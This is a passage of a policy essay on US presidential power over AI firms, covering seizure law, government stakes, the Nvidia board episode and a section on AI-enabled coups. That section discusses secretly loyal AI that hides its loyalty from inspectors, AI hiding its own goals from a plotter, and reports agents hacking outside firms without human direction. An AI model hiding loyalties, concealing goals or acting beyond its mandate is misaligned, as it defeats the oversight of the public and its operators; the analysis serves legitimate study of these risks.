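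A compulsory version would face a First Amendment challenge. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat it as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They think the Constitution probably protects algorithms but not weights, which instruct a machine and are meaningless to a human reader. The courts have not settled this. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein won rulings that the government could not require a licence to publish his encryption code, but the case ended before it reached the Supreme Court.

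For now, contracts are the most plausible way to make AI research secret. Export controls can also keep unpublished technology from foreigners, but the Commerce Department's rules generally exempt anything a company has made public. A secrecy power would make other forms of control harder to see, because a company forbidden to describe its research would struggle to explain to customers or legislators what officials have told it to change.

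### Orders drafted in advance

Since the Eisenhower administration, officials have kept draft orders, proclamations and messages to Congress ready for the president to sign in a catastrophe. These drafts are called presidential emergency action documents. None of the current documents is public. Early Cold War records describe drafts that would have declared martial law, censored the news and detained people the government thought dangerous. Budget papers show that Justice Department lawyers were revising several dozen of the documents in the 2010s. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, obtained records from George W. Bush's presidential library indicating that at least one draft under review after the September 2001 attacks concerned section 706.

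A draft order lets the president act faster but adds no legal power. Lawyers have already chosen the statute and written the findings, so the president can sign it before outsiders have read it. There is no public evidence that any draft mentions AI, but one based on the wire clause could shut down a data centre's connections, along with everyone else's, without mentioning it.

### The steel seizure of 1952

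Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer is the leading case on a president's seizure of private industry. In late 1951, with American troops fighting in Korea, the steelworkers' union and the steel companies could not agree on a new contract. President Truman sent the dispute to a federal wage board, which recommended a wage increase. The companies refused to pay it unless they could charge more for steel, and the union called a strike for 9 April 1952.

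Under the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, Truman could have asked a court to stop the strike for up to 80 days. He regarded that law as unfair to the workers, who had already postponed the strike for months. On 8 April he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to carry on as managers for the United States and follow his instructions. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and said he would accept whatever it decided, but Congress took no action.

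The companies sued. Judge David Pine ruled for them at the end of April, an appeals court suspended his order, and the Supreme Court heard the case in May. The government argued that a stoppage would endanger soldiers, and that the president could prevent one as chief executive and commander in chief. It conceded that it had not met the conditions of the two seizure statutes then in force, the Selective Service Act and the requisition title of the Defense Production Act. It called the procedures of the latter too slow for the crisis.

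On 2 June the Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found no authority for the seizure in either. When it passed Taft–Hartley, Congress had decided against letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting with two colleagues, thought Truman had acted to save defence programmes that Congress had ordered, and had left Congress free to overrule him. Truman gave the mills back at once, 55 days after seizing them, and the workers then went on strike for more than seven weeks.

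Later courts have relied less on Black's opinion than on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence, which sorts presidential acts into three categories:

1. The president acts with Congress's express or implied permission. His power is at its greatest, because he has his own authority and everything Congress can delegate.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. He can rely only on his own authority, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where events and congressional inaction may decide the outcome.
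3. He acts against Congress's express or implied will. His power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot restrict.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. He also thought that the framers, who knew what emergencies were, suspected that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies".

### Officials at a data centre's door

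Suppose war in the Pacific is days away. The Pentagon orders a developer to deliver a model that can plan air defences, and the developer refuses. The president cites section 4882 and sends officers to take over the data centre where the company trains its models. If the statute covers the seizure, the president is acting with Congress's authorization, which is Jackson's first category, and the company will probably lose. A judge would hesitate to second-guess a president who says that war is imminent.

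The company would do better to argue that section 4882 doesn't cover its building. The section applies to plants that can manufacture military supplies, and a judge might decide that a data centre isn't one. The president could not then confidently rely on the twilight zone, because Congress has specified when the military may take a plant, and a seizure outside those terms seems to fall into the third category. The same would be true if he used the Selective Service Act to place a billion-dollar order without notifying the congressional committees.

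Suppose the president sends officers to take over an AI data centre and cites no statute, only his duty as commander in chief. Truman did much the same when he seized the steel mills in 1952. The case against a president today may be stronger, because Congress let the requisition power in the Defense Production Act lapse in 1953 and kept narrower seizure laws in force. His lawyers would argue that Congress has never voted on seizing AI data centres, which puts him in Justice Jackson's second category, where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Even then he would need some constitutional authority of his own, and the Supreme Court refused to find it for Truman's steel seizure during the Korean War.

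A president would have a better claim if the AI systems themselves were the danger. If AI agents running in one data centre were attacking hospitals and the owner could not or would not stop them, a president who had the power cut for a night would be repelling an attack, and courts have long accepted that presidents may do that without waiting for Congress. But a president who stayed in the data centre after the attack ended, and put its chips to the government's use, would be in the same position as Truman, who seized the steel mills to keep them working.

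Dames & Moore v. Regan (1981) shows how a president can win in court without a statute that specifically authorizes the action. In November 1979, after Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage, President Carter froze Iran's assets under IEEPA. The deal that freed the hostages in January 1981 required the United States to cancel court orders holding Iranian property and to move American companies' claims against Iran to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, said Iran owed it about $3.4 million for work on a planned nuclear plant, and sued to keep its claim in an American court.

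The Supreme Court found that IEEPA clearly covered the frozen assets and the court orders. It found no statute that specifically allowed the president to suspend the claims, but it upheld the suspension. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that Jackson's categories mark points on a spectrum, and the Court took Congress's past conduct as a kind of consent. Congress had passed related laws giving presidents wide discretion, and had long accepted their practice of settling claims with foreign governments, including at least ten settlements since 1952.

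Government lawyers defending the seizure of a data centre would use Dames & Moore in the same way. They could cite IEEPA, the Defense Production Act, the export law and section 4882 together as evidence that Congress accepts presidential control of strategic industry. The argument would be strongest against a site rented by a foreign government or its companies, because Dames & Moore was about foreign affairs. It is much weaker against an American company with American customers. Rehnquist stressed how narrow his decision was, the firm in that case still had a tribunal to go to, and presidents have no long practice of taking over computers. They could start to build such a practice, though. Commerce held two models offline for 18 days in June, and no court ruled on it. If Congress lets several more such episodes pass, a later president's lawyers will be able to cite them as evidence of an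 established practice.

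## Ownership stakes, voluntary accords and pressure on boards

A president can gain influence over a company without ordering it to do anything. The government can buy shares, ask executives to sign a pledge, or tell directors whom it wants in charge. Because the company agrees, a judge usually has no order to strike down, and the terms may stay private.

### What the government got for its shares

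In August 2025 the Trump administration took a 9.9% stake in Intel, a struggling American chipmaker. For decades the federal government had supported private industry with grants and tax incentives and generally avoided owning shares, as Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* notes. The stake brought little formal power. Intel announced that the government would have no board seat and would vote with the board on most matters.

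Before the government bought its stake in Intel, Trump had been calling for the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. He dropped the demand once Tan had agreed to the deal. The Cable's *Court challenge threatens Trump’s industrial agenda* quotes Trump telling reporters that Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job" and "ended up giving us $10 billion". A shareholder with a tenth of the votes can't normally dismiss a chief executive, but a president who also controls subsidies, tariffs and export licences may be able to force one out anyway.

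The government paid nothing for its share in US Steel and got much more say over the company. When Trump approved US Steel's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel in 2025, he obtained a golden share, which carries vetoes over named decisions. US Steel needs the president's consent to move jobs abroad, leave Pittsburgh or close certain plants early. Later that year the company planned to halt production at Granite City, Illinois, while still paying the workers. The administration made it keep processing steel there, according to Cato Institute's *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals*. Britain has a narrower golden share in the arms maker BAE Systems, which lets the government veto decisions such as a hostile takeover, according to Washington Technology's *Federal equity investments raise troubling questions about picking winners and losers* (2026).

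The Pentagon has bought stakes mainly in mineral suppliers. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) lists a 15% stake worth $400 million in the rare-earth company MP Materials; 10% of Trilogy Metals; and 40% of a smelting venture with Korea Zinc. In September 2026, the Pentagon got unusually strong terms from Elmet, a Maine company whose tungsten goes into missiles. The Pentagon committed $450 million and may reserve for national defence all the capacity of the projects it funds, even without a declared emergency.

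| Arrangement | Votes and board seats | Vetoes | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 9.9% of shares | Votes with the board on most matters; no seat | None announced | Any gain on the shares |
| Elmet, preferred shares and warrants | Up to 19.9% of votes at first; one independent director and a non-voting observer | Certain financing, dividends and changes of control | Any gain on the shares |
| US Steel, golden share | One director | Plant closures, moving jobs abroad, moving headquarters | None |
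| Chip sales to China | None | None beyond the export licence | 15% of revenue on some chips, 25% on others |

The last row involves payments from revenue, not shares. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, in return for licences. In December Trump announced that the government would take 25% from sales of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip. The American Conservative's *Trump's Defense-Industrial Double Movement* (2026), which is sympathetic to the policy, calls the payments "export taxes". The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control law forbids fees for licence applications, so the legal basis looks weak. But a company that would rather pay than lose the Chinese market has little reason to sue. The payments also give the government a financial reason to grant licences that it is supposed to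 judge on security grounds.

By 11 November, the Cato Institute, which opposes the whole policy, had counted 41 companies in which Washington had acquired or sought a stake. *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*, also from Cato, reports that only 15 of the deals had fully closed and 22 were still at the announcement stage. The Cable's list of holdings includes makers of chips and quantum computers but no company that trains frontier models.

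Terms like Elmet's could still matter for AI, because if the Pentagon helped pay for a data hall of 50,000 chips on the same terms, it could reserve every chip for defence work without issuing a rated order. A developer that had hoped to rent the chips would have no order to contest.

### Whether the Pentagon may buy shares

Press concludes that the Pentagon has never stated a legal basis for its stakes and that its likely justifications do not hold up. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, raised the same doubt in March. The department had cited the Defense Production Act, and Reed replied that the Act does not explicitly mention equity investments (Defense One, 2026).

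The other statutes that officials cite have the same gap. They authorise grants, loans and other subsidies, and some contain loose phrases such as "other transactions", but Congress's practice counts against reading them as permission to take shares. Cato Institute's *The Government’s Unprecedented Equity Portfolio Has a Distressingly Weak Legal Foundation* points out that Congress expressly allowed equity stakes in the 2008 bank rescue and the 2020 pandemic relief law, and rejected them in the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. The government could argue that a power to fund a supplier on agreed terms includes a power to ask for shares in return. Taxpayers would then gain if the company did well, which makes this a reasonable argument about policy but doesn't show that the law allows it. The Pentagon promised Congress a legal memorandum in March 2026, and Cato was still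 waiting for it in October.

Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, brought the first major lawsuit on 5 March in Delaware, whose courts handle many disputes between shareholders and boards. He sued Tan, Intel's directors, Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the Commerce Department. Shareholder suits are one of the few ways to bring such an arrangement before a judge, because a shareholder can sue even when the company is content with the deal.

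The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would supply part of the missing authority by letting the Pentagon buy stakes in producers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries until 2037. Reason's *Trump Has Used Taxpayer Money To Purchase Stakes in Dozens of Companies* (2026) gives the limits as $500 million and half of any one company. The committee reportedly voted down a ban on stakes in businesses tied to the president's family or cabinet. It did propose an oversight board and briefings for Congress, according to Defense One's *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (2026). A separate clause would give the defence committees the unredacted terms of the Pentagon's past deals within 30 days.

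None of this would authorise a stake in an AI developer. If the bill passes, opponents of such a stake could argue that Congress chose which industries to cover and left AI out. The government could reply, using the reasoning of Dames & Moore, that Congress had watched dozens of other deals and stopped none.

### Eleven days at Nvidia

In November 2026 Trump helped decide who would run Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, although nobody has suggested that the government owns any of the company.

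On 8 November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told employees that he had been unfaithful to his wife. Reports linked him to Alice Huang, an unrelated Chinese businesswoman whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. The board accepted his resignation on 11 November and announced it the next day. On 17 November the chairman, Harvey Jones, said the directors did not intend to bring him back, but on 22 November they voted unanimously to do so. Most of these dates come from company filings summarised in IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*.

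Trump told CNBC on 23 November that he had been speaking to the board "directly and indirectly", and that the directors had asked for assurance about national security and received it. Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* quotes him as saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." He praised the directors for giving way. He said another board might have resisted, and "it would have been a disaster, in my opinion", according to the transcript in ChinaTechNews' *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026).

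Three days later the Washington Post reported that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the Defense Production Act as leverage over the board. The Act does not let a president choose a company's chief executive, but an administration official told the Post that it could force Nvidia to shift production to military projects, which would cut into the company's profits. Much of the newspapers' reporting relies on unnamed sources.

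| Claim | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| Trump spoke to directors and persuaded them | Trump, on the record |
| Officials told the board that Huang's return posed no security risk | Trump, on the record; Nvidia's statement, which names no officials |
| Trump dialled into a board meeting | Unnamed sources, to Semafor; Trump declined to confirm it |
| Vice President JD Vance acted as go-between | An unnamed person familiar with the matter |
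| Pentagon leaders discussed the Act as leverage | Three unnamed people, to the Post |
| Those discussions "never happened" | An unnamed Pentagon official |
| The board did not see the discussions as a threat | One unnamed person familiar with the board's thinking |

Cook (2026), in *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*, quotes the Pentagon official as saying that Hegseth, Feinberg and Emil Michael made no such proposal. The official also denies that there was a discussion, which contradicts the Post's sources. The claim about the board is easier to reconcile with the Post's report, because it is unclear whether anyone passed the idea on to Nvidia, and directors could hardly feel threatened by a conversation they had not heard about. But directors who had just given way to a president would have good reason to deny feeling threatened, whether or not they did.

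Nvidia's directors also had commercial reasons to change their minds. The company's shares had fallen sharply, and they rose 31% on the day it announced Huang's return. Outlook India's *'I Convinced Nvidia Board'* reports that Trump said the board was "a lot easier to convince" than it had been a week and a half earlier.

Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, defended the intervention on 29 November. He said Trump made sure that directors who had read false stories got accurate information, and that they then made "a private sector decision". He argued that Nvidia's lead in chips is a matter of national security, but conceded in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) that "You don't want the government telling everybody who should be CEO". It is proper for a government to correct a board's mistaken belief about a security risk, and only the government could do so with much authority.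 But by his own account, Trump also told the directors what to decide.

The Wall Street Journal's editorial board suggested that Trump had assured the directors that his administration would not punish Nvidia over possible export-control or securities violations if they rehired Huang. The Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board* reports this as the Wall Street Journal's suggestion, not as a documented promise. If confirmed, such an assurance would change the account of the episode.

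The episode gave the executive branch no formal power over any chip or model, but Huang now owes his job partly to a president whose Commerce Department decides what he may sell to China. Future directors also know how the White House reacts when a board removes an executive it values. Senators from both parties have asked which officials advised the board and on what evidence. Huang testified to House committees behind closed doors on 1 December, according to RealClearPolitics' *Trump* (2026).

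### Three voluntary arrangements

Executive Order 14409, the June order on early government access to models, binds only federal agencies, so developers can legally stay out of the scheme. They became less free to do so once officials began to describe the shutdown of Fable as a warning.

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page. (The administration had decided to call AI "super intelligence", and an order of the same day told agencies to do likewise.) As Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out, each company agreed to four things:

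- controls that monitor models in training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and that stop models from hacking other systems
- an internal team to check that the controls work and fix them if they don't
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board to receive reports from both

These promises cover the companies' own conduct and give officials no say over releases. Trump called the approach "self-policing", and the text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

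Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Michael from the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. Vance and Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times. The Force has 120 days, or until 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement, to report to the president on AI's risks, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. Under its reported charter, it must also study whether the law should require AI laboratories to disclose security breaches.

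The Force can't order a company to do anything, but its members can through the offices they already hold. Ferguson's commission investigates companies, Hegseth controls defence contracts, and Michael has openly named export controls as a way to keep developers compliant. A developer that gets a polite request from the Force has to consider these powers before answering.

### When persuasion becomes coercion

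American officials may argue for what they want, even bluntly. The leading case on when argument becomes coercion is National Rifle Association v. Vullo, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2024. After a school shooting in Florida in 2018, Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties to gun groups. The NRA alleged that she also privately told executives of Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

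Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment, because officials may not use private companies to punish speech they dislike. This held whether the offer was called a threat or an inducement. The Court considered four factors, none decisive alone: the official's words and tone, whether the official had power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

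Hegseth's treatment of Anthropic in February meets all four conditions. He set a deadline, controlled the contracts, named two penalties, and faced a company that took him seriously enough to go to court. The Nvidia case is harder to judge. Trump plainly had power over the company, but he describes an enthusiastic tone, and the only evidence of how the board felt is one unnamed person's denial. The strongest evidence of coercion would be proof that someone told the directors about the Defense Production Act or offered them leniency, much as Vullo allegedly did with Lloyd's.

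Even with that proof, Vullo might not help, because it protects speech and a board's choice of chief executive is not obviously speech. Vullo would fit better if officials pressed a developer to change what its model says about the president, though courts have yet to decide how far the First Amendment protects a model's answers. Winning may also bring little, since an appeals court held in 2025, after the Supreme Court's ruling, that Vullo herself was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

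The NRA could sue because it was the target of pressure applied through Lloyd's. At Nvidia and Intel, the company under pressure also agreed to the result, so it has no wish to complain. Companies do sometimes refuse. In July 2026 Lutnick sought 51% of Pure Lithium, a battery start-up, which offered 9.9% and then withdrew. Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt* relies on reporting by Reuters, which had seen a memorandum by the company's lawyers. Pure Lithium was already talking to other possible partners. A company that depends on export licences or federal contracts would find it much harder to refuse.

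### Why governments like agreements

Agreements can be reached faster than laws can be passed. The Accord is one page long, while a bill on the same subject would need months and 60 votes in the Senate. Officials and companies can also revise an agreement's terms as models change, and they don't need to set up an agency first. Clayton says he expects AI governance to develop through dialogue, and he cites the risk management that the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve encourage. These examples are less informal than they sound, because Congress created both bodies and gave them legal powers to use when dialogue fails.

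The best argument for government ownership is that markets underinvest in things a country needs in a crisis. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations gives the example of rare-earth magnets. The United States was the main producer in the 1990s and now depends on China. Sanjay Patnaik of the Brookings Institution doubts that certain plants would exist in America without public money. Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026) says the strategy seems to be working for MP Materials. These examples support spending public money on supply, but they don't explain why the government also needs shares or vetoes when it could lend or sign long-term contracts.

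Critics object mostly to what happens after the government takes a stake. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, says that stakes give the government influence over how companies are run "kind of indefinitely", and the next president inherits that influence. The government may also favour a supplier it partly owns over a cheaper rival. The Senate committee that wants to authorise more stakes concedes in its report a "high possibility for distorting markets or corruption". Representative Lori Trahan complains that the Super Intelligence Force has no lasting strategy backed by Congress.

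Informal arrangements are easiest to defend when the company can refuse without penalty. Government testing of a model before release can be useful to both sides, and so can an outside audit. A request for either is much more troubling when it comes from an official who is also deciding the company's export licence. Publishing the terms would let competitors, shareholders and Congress see what each side had received, though it would not remove the pressure. The Senate clause on past deals would require disclosure only from the Pentagon, and only to the defence committees.

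## What an executive could do with exclusive or loyal AI

The golden share in US Steel lets the president keep a mill open, but steelworkers still have to run it, and they can strike. Power stations, telephone networks and armies depend on people in the same way. But AI may come to do the work itself, including the work of the soldiers, officials and engineers whom every ruler has needed. A ruler who controlled it would have less reason to care whether those people agreed with him.

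The argument comes mainly from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. In it, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a state. They consider systems that beat the best human experts at weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Many researchers think such systems could plausibly arrive within five or ten years, but many others disagree.

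### Why rulers need other people

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coups are rare in established democracies. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains why, drawing on Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*. He says a military coup succeeds when soldiers believe it has already succeeded. The plotters take a radio station, announce that the generals are with them, and wait. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so if nobody objects, a tenth of the army can get the rest to go along. In the United States, this mechanism protects the government, because soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect other soldiers to be too.

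An elected leader who wants to keep power usually removes the checks on him one at a time. Davidson calls this an executive coup, and his clearest example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Such a leader needs fewer soldiers but many more officials to watch his opponents, bring prosecutions and run elections. Any of these officials can refuse, work slowly or talk to a newspaper.

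Control of another valuable industry doesn't remove this dependence. Oil revenue can make a government rich enough to neglect its taxpayers, and Forethought thinks AI revenue might do the same. But an oil state still has to hire people to police protests, whereas AI could do some of that policing itself. AI would also let a government exercise legal powers it now lacks the staff to use, for example by checking every opponent's tax returns for small errors.

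### AI that openly obeys the leader

Suppose tension with China rises and the Pentagon hurries to buy robots that can replace infantry. The president says that, as commander in chief, he should be able to give the robots orders. Critics want the robots to check whether an order is legal. The Pentagon replies that no drone has ever checked this, and that a delay could lose a war. The manufacturer trains the robots to obey both the law and the president, without settling which comes first. A year later, the president orders them to clear a protest, an order that human soldiers would have refused.

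Davidson thinks this could be enough for a coup without help from brilliant AI strategists. The president would act in plain sight, claim a legitimate reason for each step, and gradually ignore the courts and Congress as it became clear that nobody could stop him. He could win with only a tenth of the machines obeying him if the rest had instructions to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. This is a problem for designers, because doing nothing seems like the safe response to a doubtful order.

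A seizure of control could make such an outcome easier. An "any lawful use" clause stops a developer from objecting to autonomous weapons, and an order to retrain a model could remove the model's own refusals. Neither makes a weapon loyal to the president personally, because someone still has to decide whose orders prevail. The law on that point is unsettled. Davidson believes an army of robots that obeys one man clearly conflicts with the Constitution's design, but he is not confident that the text, read line by line, forbids it.

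An executive could also use loyal AI in civilian offices. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president installs AI systems across the executive branch and tells them to put his directives first, subject to only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and newspapers protest, but the courts allow it. This would probably require less advanced technology than the military scenario, because AI is already far better at handling documents than at doing a soldier's physical tasks.

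### AI that only the leader can use

Exclusive access is dangerous because it gives a president better AI than the people who could check his power. If opposition parties, judges and journalists had AI as good as his, they could use it to expose his plans and answer his lawyers. Forethought expects the gap to grow because rising costs will reduce the number of developers, and because AI that speeds up AI research could put one of them far ahead. That developer might then cut off most of its staff from the strongest models on security grounds, while the chief executive or a few senior officials kept their access.

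Officials already have some influence over access, through the early look at models under Order 14409 and the list of approved Mythos users that Lutnick issued in June. Neither gave the executive exclusive access, because Anthropic's staff and the approved organisations also had Mythos. But the order's head start of up to 30 days would matter much more if AI research became several times faster. An executive could also let others use a model but keep most of the chips through its allocation power, so that only the government could run the model on a large scale.

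With such an advantage, a head of state could plan campaigns, find loopholes in constitutional safeguards and choose which opponents to prosecute. In another of Forethought's scenarios, he launches a cyberattack on his own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. The evidence for the emergency would then come from the person it benefits, and outsiders without comparable AI might be unable to show who was responsible.

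Davidson is less sure that exclusive access would be enough by itself. A leader would most obviously use it to ask how to get loyal systems into the army and the ministries. Otherwise he would need something closer to science fiction, such as automated factories that secretly built a private army of drones.

### Hidden loyalties

A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve its institution but actually serves one person. A court or an opposition party might consult it for years and get slightly worse advice whenever that person's interests were at stake. If such systems helped develop later ones, they could pass the loyalty on, and systems used by the armed forces might eventually have it too.

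Hidden loyalty in an AI model is more useful to a company leader than to a head of state. A company's chief executive has no lawful claim to command an army, so he would have to hide a model's loyalty to him. He would also risk an investigator finding a stored copy of the model years later and examining it with better tests. A president can demand obedience openly, but he might still want a hidden loyalty if he expected to leave office, or if Congress and allied governments were going to rely on the same model. He would be better placed to get one if his administration already directed a developer's training in secret.

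Filan suggested that a plotter might hesitate because an AI that can hide its loyalty from everyone else might also be hiding goals of its own from him. Davidson replied that the plotter might have much better tests than outsiders and so feel safe. If the plotter were wrong, the coup could still succeed, but he would then lose power to the AI.

### How much of this exists

The 2026 models have some of the capabilities the argument assumes. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies in July without human direction. In November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned of models that improve themselves, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

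| Capability | Use to a head of state | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Disabling or taking over military and government systems | Strong: the July attacks, and the Anthropic models shut off in June |
| Persuasion | Winning elections; making a takeover seem inevitable | Strong on single topics: in a University of Zurich experiment on Reddit, AI comments were among the most persuasive, as Davidson recalls it |
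| Political strategy | Outmanoeuvring courts and legislators | Thin: Davidson expected this to come later than coding and mathematics |
| AI research without people | Replacing engineers who might refuse or leak | Partial: Wang says forthcoming models could automate the work |
| Combat without soldiers | Replacing troops who might refuse | Weak: Amodei thought Claude not yet reliable enough for this |
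| Loyalty that inspectors cannot find | Controlling institutions that think the AI serves them | Crude: in 2025 Forethought called such deception basic and easy to discover |

Townhall also reports that unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic have solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. This is weak evidence that the models would be good at politics. A proof can be checked soon after a model writes it, so developers can train on the result, but a political plan may take years to succeed or fail, and nobody can rerun it.

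The July attacks count partly against the theory. They show that AI agents can carry out a large operation without human help, an ability a plotter would want. But nobody at OpenAI had ordered the operation, and a president would take a great risk by attempting a coup with agents that might choose their own targets.

### An estimate of one in ten

Filan asked Davidson how likely the United States was to suffer an AI-enabled coup. Davidson said 10%, but called the number "very made up" and gave no time limit. The description of another interview, Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, gives a 10% estimate over 30 years. That interview first appeared as Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025).

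Davidson thought it fairly likely that a few companies would build superintelligent AI, that the government could take control of it if it tried, and that company leaders wanted more power. As evidence for the last, he cited Elon Musk's changes to the instructions of his chatbot Grok, which made it promote political views Musk liked. He thought two further steps were less likely, at about 40% each: someone would have to decide to do something as extreme as installing a secret loyalty before the world had put checks in place, and the plan would then have to work.

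Two steps at 40% each give a combined chance of 16%, so his 10% allows for some further doubt about the earlier conditions. As he talked, he thought the figure should perhaps be higher, since either a company or the executive could stage a coup. If each route had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one coup would be 19%.

The calculation applies more to companies than to presidents. He had in mind an extreme decision by a company executive, and the technical hurdle was mostly getting a hidden loyalty into military equipment. A president who demanded open obedience would not face either in the same form, but would have to defeat political opponents in public. Neither 40% figure is based on data, so the estimate is best read as one informed person's judgement that the risk is neither negligible nor probable.

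### Rivals, soldiers and engineers

Exclusive access is hard to obtain while several developers are closely matched. At the end of 2025, the five leading American developers were within a factor of three of one another in compute, which is a good reason to doubt that anyone could have exclusive access today. A president who captured one of them would still face people with access to the others. Forethought replies that the first developer to automate its research might quickly leave the rest behind.

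Competition is also a weaker check on presidents than on companies. A company cannot order its rivals to stop, but a president can send export-control letters to all of them or claim their chips. A president can also pit AI companies against each other, as OpenAI's quick deal with the Pentagon in February suggests. Rival states do even less to protect a country from its own leader. Fear of falling behind China is the most likely excuse for deploying military AI before anyone has tested it properly.

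The professionalism of the armed forces is probably the best protection for now. American soldiers would be very reluctant to help a president break the law, and Davidson notes that Trump has already had friction with the military over its use against protests. The forces also check what they buy for hostile code, partly because they worry about Chinese spies. Future equipment will run on hundreds of different AI systems, so a developer who secretly controlled one model might not control all of it. But these defences are designed to keep intruders out of the chain of command. Because a president is at the top of that chain, they protect against him only while enough of the people below him can refuse his orders.

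AI also depends on private engineers to an unusual degree. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the US government started the atomic bomb project, oversaw it and understood the science, but did none of this for AI. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* argues that the bomb showed scientists have considerable influence. AI staff have started to use theirs. After the July attacks, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter urging the industry to slow down. Davidson also says a company could not ask its staff to keep a coup secret.

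The bomb project also shows how little such influence may achieve. Hastings-Woodhouse recalls that many of its scientists opposed using the weapon on Japan, in the Franck Report and a petition by Leo Szilard, but the government used it anyway. Engineers who still have their jobs can at least leak information or refuse orders. If AI takes over the research, a leader could dismiss them before giving an order they would object to.

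### Are companies the greater danger?

Many people worry more about the companies than about the state. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants the state to confiscate the AI companies, not bail them out. Company leaders have an advantage over presidents because they have exclusive access to their newest models by default. They also face few legal constraints on using them, and nobody elected them. Townhall cites a September poll in which most respondents wanted an immediate halt to superintelligence development.

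Nationalisation would put these models under someone who also commands the police and the army. Ackerman himself worries that AI is becoming embedded in the security state, and public ownership could embed it further. Gibbons (2026), in War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects to any arrangement that lets one person make such decisions, whether that person is Sam Altman or a president. She compares it to the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Polls show that most Americans dislike that authority, members of Congress have proposed limits on it, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch.

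Davidson does not think it obvious whether a company or a president poses the greater danger. A company starts with better access to AI but has to hide what it is doing, while a president has to gain access but can pursue his aims openly. Weak control over companies is a good reason to regulate them, but it supports state ownership only if the state's own use of AI would have better checks.

### A single government project

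Some US officials already speak of AI as a national project. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The United States has not set up an equivalent of the Manhattan Project for AI, though leading developers have committed $2.4 billion of compute to the Genesis Mission, a federal research programme.

The security case for a single project is that competing companies have a reason to cut corners. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful rival was overtaking it. A single project could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it without worrying about other American developers. It could also use government security to guard against theft, whereas thieves can target the least secure of several companies. Pooling the country's chips might increase the American lead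 over China, which would allow time to slow down when the risks were highest.

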